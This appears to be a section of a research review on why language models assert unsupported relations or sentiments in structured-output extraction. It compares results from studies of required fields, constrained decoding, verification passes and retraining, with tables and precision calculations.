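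Overconfidence is a poor explanation for GPT-5.5's fabrications. The posts and the question stayed the same when the output format changed, and 39 of 40 prose replies gave no unsupported account of people's reactions. If overconfidence about those reactions were the cause, the model should have described them in prose too. In the ticket test, it entered an invented sentiment and noted in the same reply that the quotation was missing.

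GPT-5.5's answers changed when the output format changed, even though the text stayed the same. We would expect this if the format affects how probable something must be before the model asserts it. If the format has no escape value, a model must choose an option or break the format, even when it gives every option a very low probability. The study didn't measure confidence, so the format may also have changed how confident GPT-5.5 was.

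The open-weight models' results need another explanation, because most of these models fabricated in nearly all their prose answers. Switching from prose to required fields raised the fabrication rate by 35 percentage points for Gemma 4 e4B, by 18 for Mistral 7B and by 12 or less for the others. The models may not have detected that the replies were missing, may have relied on what they had learned about how people usually react to such posts, or may have been overconfident.

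Phi-4's results give some evidence of a low bar for making assertions. Its fabrication rate under the required schema fell from 100% to zero when an instruction not to infer sentiment was added, and it returned null in every field. It may have recognised that evidence was missing once the instruction made this relevant, or it may have followed the instruction without judging the evidence. The same instruction had no effect on GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. The test had only ten trials per model.

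The samples are large enough to establish the main result for GPT-5.5. With 40 trials, the 95% confidence intervals are 0–13% for prose and 91–100% for required fields. The samples are too small to tell whether Haiku's 55% and 58% really differ. Usman worked alone, wrote all the test material in English, and reached the commercial models through their developers' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions.

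PhantomFill also differs from relation extraction in that its inputs contain no evidence about the reactions or the calls. A news article gives evidence for some relations and not others, so a model extracting relations has to judge whether the article supports a relation for every pair of events. However, doubt may be even harder to express in an edge than in PhantomFill's fields, because an edge has no free-text field if the events and relation types both come from fixed lists.

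### When the format does allow "none"

A model can also leave an escape value unused because a program enforces the format. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested three small Qwen3 models on choosing one of ten software tools for a request, or answering "None" if no tool fitted. The prompt was always the same, but in one condition the models wrote freely, and in another constrained decoding restricted them to the ten names and "None". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for requests in English.

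| Model | No tool fits, free text | No tool fits, constrained | A tool fits, free text | A tool fits, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.0 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 72.5 |

When the output was constrained, all three models became worse at declining and better at choosing the right tool, so their threshold for naming a tool fell. With requests in Korean, only the 1.7B model became clearly worse at declining. Because the prompts were identical, the models began each answer with the same probabilities in both conditions, so the constraint can't have raised their initial confidence.

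These results don't contradict Nguyen and colleagues' proof, which assumes that only one exact answer counts as correct. In free text, a model can decline in several ways. For example, it might give a probability of 30% to "None", 35% to "The answer is None" and 35% to the name of a weather tool. It is then more likely to decline than to choose the tool. But constrained decoding rules out the longer refusal, which makes the tool more likely than "None", by 54% to 46%. In an exploratory analysis consistent with this explanation, Lee found that the penalty rose steeply when constrained decoding ruled out more than about half of the probability on the first token.

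Aguda and colleagues varied the output format for relations themselves in the study of "no relation" pairs described earlier. All three prompts allowed "no relation" as an answer. The first otherwise restricted GPT-4 to a list of relation types, the second also let it propose new types, and the third had no list. The table gives the share of pairs for which GPT-4 asserted a relation that wasn't on the list.

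| Relations allowed | Company reports | News and web text |
|---|---|---|
| Listed types only | less than 0.1% | 14–15% |
| Listed types or new ones | 7–10% | 27–28% |
| Any, with no list | 82% | 77–82% |

The sentences and the escape value stayed the same, but GPT-4 asserted far more relations when it could choose its own labels. Many of these relations may be correct, because the annotators' "no relation" meant only that none of the listed types applied. The low rates in the first row may also leave out listed relations that the sentence didn't support, because an appendix to the paper defines a hallucination as a label outside the list.

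Aguda and colleagues mainly studied what they call conservative bias, in which a model names a suitable relation that isn't on the list, such as "shareholder of", in its written reasoning but gives "no relation" as its final answer. This loses information without lowering precision, since the gold label is also "no relation". They say that conservative bias is twice as common as hallucination, but the rates they report for GPT-4 on news and web text are 7% to 8% for conservative bias and 14% to 15% for hallucination. The paper also defines the two rates with different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable.

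If the list had no "no relation" option, a model that found none of the listed relations in the text would have to choose the nearest type or break the format. Even a cautious model could then assert a false relation.

### Structured output from documents that contain the answers

Structured formats do much less harm when the input contains the answer. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking six open-weight models for a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format with constrained decoding lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format without enforcement. A general loss of ability in JSON is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's jump from 2% to 100%, though the paper didn't test GPT-5.5.

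Results on long documents are mixed. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six commercial models extract data from 35 PDF files, first with the schema in the prompt and then with each provider's structured-output mode. The share of valid replies fell from 51% to 37%, even though the mode is meant to guarantee validity. Most of the fall came from one résumé schema, which all three providers rejected as unsupported.

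GPT-5's accuracy on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0% in this mode, but Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 84.6% to 88.5%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that constrained decoding can hurt because a model can no longer skip a difficult field or enter null, but they didn't test this separately. The accuracy figures also combine missing, invented and misread values, so they don't show whether GPT-5 invented more values.

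*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on extracting data from images. All six got fewer fields right with structured-output modes than with a schema in the prompt, by 1.7 to 5.1 points. The score is close to recall and invented fields don't lower it, so, like the ExtractBench figures, it can't measure over-prediction.

### Graph prompts with no "no relation" option

A prompt that asks for a whole graph usually has no "no relation" option, but the model can simply leave a relation out, which it can't do with a required field. It can no longer do so freely if the prompt sets a minimum number of relations or asks for a link to every event. Under constrained decoding, it also has to finish any triple it starts, even if none of the permitted relation types fits.

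A missing escape value can't explain the worst over-prediction in the earlier studies. Llama3 could have answered "no" to each of Tan and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, as could GPT-4 in Gao and colleagues' tests, but both answered "yes" far too often. They behaved more like PhantomFill's open-weight models, which rarely used the escape values they had, than like GPT-5.5, which used them every time.

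When a prompt requires a relation for every pair, precision can't exceed the base rate. In the Marden example, a model that labelled all three gold pairs correctly would still have a precision of only 3/20, or 0.15. Adding an escape value removes this limit, but the gain depends on how often the model uses it. The false-positive rate F in the earlier formula for precision becomes the share of unrelated pairs to which the model still assigns a relation. The table gives the resulting precision for a base rate of 5%, about the level in Tan and colleagues' articles, assuming the model labels every related pair correctly.

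| Unrelated pairs given the escape value | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.34 |
| 95% | 0.51 |

Gemma 4 26B used escape values better than any other open-weight model PhantomFill tested, avoiding fabrication in 40% of the trials that offered them. At that rate, adding "no relation" as an escape value to a pairwise prompt would raise precision by only three points.

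## What happens when unsupported relations are filtered or trained away

An escape value helps only if the model uses it. Developers can instead delete unsupported relations after the model asserts them, or train it to assert fewer. These repairs also give evidence about the cause. If a model rejects a relation it has just asserted, without new information, the assertion didn't reflect a firm judgement about the text, and the likelier cause is a low threshold for asserting relations. If the model still accepts the relation, and only another model or further training corrects the error, the model may be overconfident or unable to tell that the evidence is missing.

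### Precision after a verification pass

A verification pass checks each proposed relation against the text and drops those that fail. Let p be the precision before the pass, t the share of true relations that it keeps and f the share of false ones that it keeps. The precision formula used earlier for event pairs then applies, with p as the base rate, t as the recall and f as the false-positive rate:

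precision after = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

recall after = t × recall before

For a given starting precision, the result depends only on the ratio t/f.

Suppose a model asserts 100 relations, of which 20 are true, and the gold annotation contains 40. The table shows the same checker at three levels of strictness, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 at each.

| Checker | True kept | False kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
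|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Lenient | 19 (95%) | 48 (60%) | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Moderate | 16 (80%) | 24 (30%) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Strict | 8 (40%) | 4 (5%) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Doubling the precision loses a fifth of the true relations, and raising it to two-thirds loses three-fifths. To raise precision from 20% to 80%, a checker would have to keep true relations 16 times as often as false ones. If it kept 80% of the true relations, it could keep only 5% of the false ones.

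### Checking triples with a separate model

*PERSEUS* (Dalal and McGinty, 2026) uses Llama3-8B to extract triples and a separate program to check each one. The program finds the three sentences in the source that best match the triple. BART-Large-MNLI, a much smaller model trained on natural language inference, then estimates the probability that a sentence entails the triple, and the program accepts the triple if that probability is above 0.7. If a sentence falls short by itself, the program adds an earlier sentence and checks again.

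They tested the system on CaRB, a benchmark for extracting triples without a fixed list of relation types.

| CaRB | Llama3-8B alone | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct triples | 2,232 | 1,722 |
| Incorrect triples | 1,229 | 558 |
| Precision | 64.5% | 75.5% |
| Recall | 74.2% | 57.2% |
| F1 | 69% | 65% |

Precision rose by 11 percentage points and false positives fell by 54.6%, but correct triples also fell by 23%. In the formula, t is about 0.77 and f about 0.45. The same filter would raise the precision of a list from 20% to only about 30%. The values of t and f are approximate because the checked output matched 151 gold triples that the unchecked output had missed, and deleting triples shouldn't add matches.

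Dalal and McGinty also report a significance test for the gain in precision, but the test uses counts of gold triples found or missed, so it shows that recall fell. The gain in precision is still too large to be chance, given more than 2,000 triples on each side of the comparison.

As a shortcut, the check accepts any triple whose subject and object both occur in one of the retrieved sentences, whether or not that sentence entails the triple. In the Marden example, it would accept (flood, caused, storm), which reverses cause and effect, because the first sentence mentions both events. Dalal and McGinty acknowledge that this rule can accept unrelated pairs, but they don't report how many triples passed because of it.

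Matching words can also make a check too strict. The string matching that Wesslund and colleagues first tried would have wrongly deleted most of their triples if they had used it as a filter.

The PERSEUS result shows that a program can detect many of Llama3's errors from the source text alone, but not whether Llama3 could have detected them itself.

### Asking the same model again

Sun tested ways of removing unsupported relations from GPT-5.2's output, and the results depended on the method. One method was chain-of-verification, in which a model writes questions to test its own draft, answers them and then revises the draft. GPT-5.2 cut its list for the DocRED documents from 15,515 triples to 12,933. Measured against the fuller Re-DocRED annotation, precision stayed at 47% while recall fell from 21% to 18%. The revised list had 84% as many correct triples as the draft and 83% as many incorrect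 ones, so the cuts were almost unrelated to whether a triple was right.

A model that deletes a relation when asked to revise therefore hasn't necessarily found anything wrong with it. The deletions are evidence that the model set a low bar for asserting relations only if it deletes mainly false ones. It did so to some extent with Self-Refine, the method that removed both true and false relations on DocRED. On DWIE, where the annotation is nearly complete, 48% of the triples that GPT-5.2 deleted were true, compared with 73% of the triples in its first draft. Precision rose from 73% to 83%, and recall fell from 62% to 53%. As on DocRED, GPT-5.2 could identify some of the weak assertions it had made, but it also deleted many correct ones.

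Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HCRE*, had a model verify its answers without reviewing a draft. The task was to name the relation between two entities that appear in different documents, from a list of 277. They suspected that the long list was itself a problem, so they fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and randomly removed options in both training and testing. F1 rose substantially as the list got shorter. Some of that gain is automatic, because a shorter list contains fewer wrong answers.

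HCRE avoids the long list by arranging the relations in a tree. Llama-3.1-8B first predicts whether any valid relation holds. If so, it selects a subject area such as politics or finance, then a pair of entity types, and finally the relation. At each step, the model gives its best and second-best options. The program then prompts the model three more times, replacing one or both of these options with the more specific ones beneath them in the tree. If at least two of the new answers agree with the first choice, the program accepts it. Otherwise, it removes that option and repeats the step.

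| Llama-3.1-8B | F1, naming the relation | F1, detecting any relation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choice from the full list | 38.1 | 41.4 |
| Tree without verification | 37.7 | 47.3 |
| Tree with verification | 45.4 | 58.2 |

The tree alone gave the model fewer options at each step, which helped it detect that two entities were related but did not help it name the relation. Adding verification improved both scores, but the full method needed almost four times as many model calls as direct choice. On DocRED, which has 96 relation types, the full method raised F1 only from 60.8 to 61.6.

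Verification does not seem to have worked by removing unsupported relations. Ma and colleagues don't report precision, but it can be estimated from the model's accuracy at each level of the tree. On the first decision, whether any relation holds, accuracy was 35% without verification and 73% with it. These figures must cover only related pairs, because about 94% of pairs are unrelated, and a model that was wrong about 65% of all pairs couldn't reach an F1 of 47. If the accuracies are recall, the F1 scores imply that precision on this decision fell from about 74% to 49%. The model went from asserting about half as many relations as the gold annotation contains to asserting about one and a half times as many.

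Verification can make a model assert more relations as well as fewer, and it made this one assert about three times as many. The model had asserted too few before, probably because most of its training pairs were unrelated. F1 improved because recall rose by more than precision fell.

### An independent checker against the model's own confidence

Lin and colleagues used one model to check another's triples. Qwen3.5-27B checked triples from GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1-mini checked those from Qwen3.5-27B. The checker received the document, the relation definitions and one triple, but not the extractor's confidence or the evidence it had cited. It judged whether the document supported the triple, answering yes or no, and the researchers recorded the probability of "yes".

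This probability ranked GPT-4.1's triples with an AUROC of 0.846, compared with 0.792 for GPT-4.1's own stated confidence. For Qwen's triples, the figures were 0.783 and 0.754.

The next table puts these checks on the same scale as the others. Correct triples that survive a check count as hits, and incorrect ones that survive count as false alarms. For Lin and colleagues' data, the table assumes that a program deletes the 30% of triples with the worst scores.

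| Check | Correct kept | Incorrect kept | d′ | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, chain-of-verification | 84% | 83% | 0.0 | 0.47 → 0.47 |
| GPT-5.2, Self-Refine | 84% | 51% | 1.0 | 0.46 → 0.59 |
| PERSEUS | 77% | 45% | 0.9 | 0.64 → 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-27B's own confidence | 89% | 56% | 1.1 | 0.42 → 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1-mini checking Qwen3.5-27B | 92% | 54% | 1.3 | 0.42 → 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1's own confidence | 92% | 60% | 1.1 | 0.31 → 0.40 |
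| Qwen3.5-27B checking GPT-4.1 | 99% | 57% | 2.2 | 0.31 → 0.43 |

The independent check worked best on GPT-4.1's triples, where deleting 30% of the list removed only 1% of the correct ones, compared with 8% when the deletions were based on GPT-4.1's own confidence. On Qwen's triples the advantage was small. This difference between the two sets seems to come from the triples rather than the checkers, since it was about as large when a third model, Kimi-K2.5, checked both sets for 100 documents.

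These figures don't prove that a checker has to be a different model. Lin and colleagues didn't ask GPT-4.1 the same yes-or-no question about its own triples, so some of the advantage may come from judging one triple at a time instead of writing a whole list. The rows for GPT-5.2 come from a different extraction setup, and part of Self-Refine's score comes only from GPT-5.2 spelling some entity names better in its revision.

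Detecting more errors can make the finished graph slightly less precise. In one version of Lin and colleagues' simulation, the reviewer had time to check a fifth of GPT-4.1's triples, and corrected the wrong ones where possible and deleted the others. Adding the checker's verdicts to the information that guided the reviewer raised the number of errors corrected or deleted from 1,658 to 1,685. But the number corrected fell from 345 to 288, because more of the errors had no correct version, and the graph's precision fell by 0.3 points.

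### Training a small model on reasoning

Filtering doesn't change the extractor itself. Zhao and Yan instead tried to train small models not to label non-causal pairs as causal. They measured success mainly with their causal hallucination rate, which is the accuracy on causal pairs minus the accuracy on non-causal pairs. On EventStoryLine, their training cut this rate from 84 to 6 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and raised the mean of the two accuracies from 53% to 66%. Training on yes-or-no labels alone left the rate at 67 points.

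The more successful version learned from written reasoning. A large model, Qwen3-235B, wrote two worked examples, and Llama3.1-8B imitated them to explain thousands of labelled pairs. Zhao and Yan kept only the explanations that reached the right answer, and the small model rewrote these in its own words before training on them. In a preliminary test, longer explanations worked better. Those averaging 242 tokens brought the rate down to 60, and those averaging 482 tokens brought it down to 31.

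The published rates and mean accuracies are enough to calculate how often each version accepted a pair as causal, and from that to calculate its sensitivity and criterion.

| Model and training | Causal pairs accepted | Non-causal pairs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, none | 95% | 89% | 0.40 | −1.42 |
| Labels only | 90% | 77% | 0.56 | −1.01 |
| Reasoning as Llama3.1-8B wrote it | 68% | 55% | 0.34 | −0.30 |
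| Reasoning rewritten by Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69% | 37% | 0.83 | −0.09 |
| Llama3.2-1B, none | 94% | 83% | 0.60 | −1.24 |
| Reasoning rewritten by Llama3.2-1B | 68% | 41% | 0.69 | −0.12 |

Training on Llama3.1-8B's original wording removed most of Qwen's bias towards answering yes but did not improve its sensitivity. (Zhao and Yan give two different rates for this version, 30.4 and 23.4, but sensitivity is about the same with either.) Only training on the rewritten reasoning doubled Qwen's sensitivity. Llama3.2-1B's sensitivity hardly changed, so its improvement came almost entirely from a stricter threshold for answering yes.

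The untrained Qwen model was little better than chance at telling supported relations from unsupported ones. As a filter, it would have raised a list's precision from 20% to only 21%, so asking it to check its own answers in the same way would have been almost no use. Its errors came from more than a low threshold for accepting relations, and correcting them took training.

Precision improved much less than the causal hallucination rate did. At EventStoryLine's base rate, precision rose from about 19% to 29%, and recall fell from 95% to 69%. On Causal-TimeBank, which the model had not seen in training, the hallucination rate fell from 85 to 11 points, but precision rose only from about 4% to 7% because so few pairs there are causal.

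One published example suggests what the training changed. A lawyer argued that Lindsay Lohan should be allowed to stay at a treatment centre until a judge approved her placement. Before training, Qwen's answer was that the argument caused the approval. Afterwards, its answer was no, on the grounds that the passage described a future approval "not shown to be caused by the argument". The change looks like better detection of missing evidence. Zhao and Yan didn't measure confidence, so it is unknown whether the model was overconfident before training or became less so.

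False hints also had fairly little effect on the trained model. When the prompt included a false hint about the answer to every question, mean accuracy fell only from 66% to 63%.

Successful retraining doesn't show where the original bias came from. The survey by Zhao and colleagues repeats Gao and colleagues' suggestion that it came from reporting bias in the training text, but a few thousand examples could correct the bias whether it came from there or from post-training.

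Training on answers alone can work better than training on reasoning as well. When Sun fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to extract whole lists of relations, the version trained on the relations alone had an F1 of 0.41 on DocRED, compared with 0.33 for the version that also learned to write reasoning and a consistency check. On DWIE the scores were 0.72 and 0.54. A complete list of relations contains far more information than a single yes or no, which may be why it was enough to learn from. Writing reasoning also made the model get stuck repeating itself on about a third of the documents in early tests.

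### Reinforcement learning for scientific extraction

In *Beyond path selection*, Li, Di and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to extract relations between the methods, tasks and datasets in scientific papers. The model's relation F1 was 7.1% before training, 42.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 48.8% after reinforcement learning with F1 as the reward. The best version reached 66.8% after training on a fixed reasoning template, followed by reinforcement learning with a broader reward.

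Part of that reward was for citing evidence, which ought to discourage unsupported relations, but the program checked only that the cited words occurred in the source, not that they supported the relation. Li and colleagues don't report the separate effect of this part of the reward.

They give no precision figures, but F1 sets a lower limit on precision. Because recall can't exceed 1, precision must be at least F1/(2 − F1), which is 50% for the best version and only 4% for the untrained model. The untrained model's true precision could have been far higher if it returned very few relations. The rise in F1 could therefore come mostly from finding more true relations, with little change in the share of returned relations that were false.
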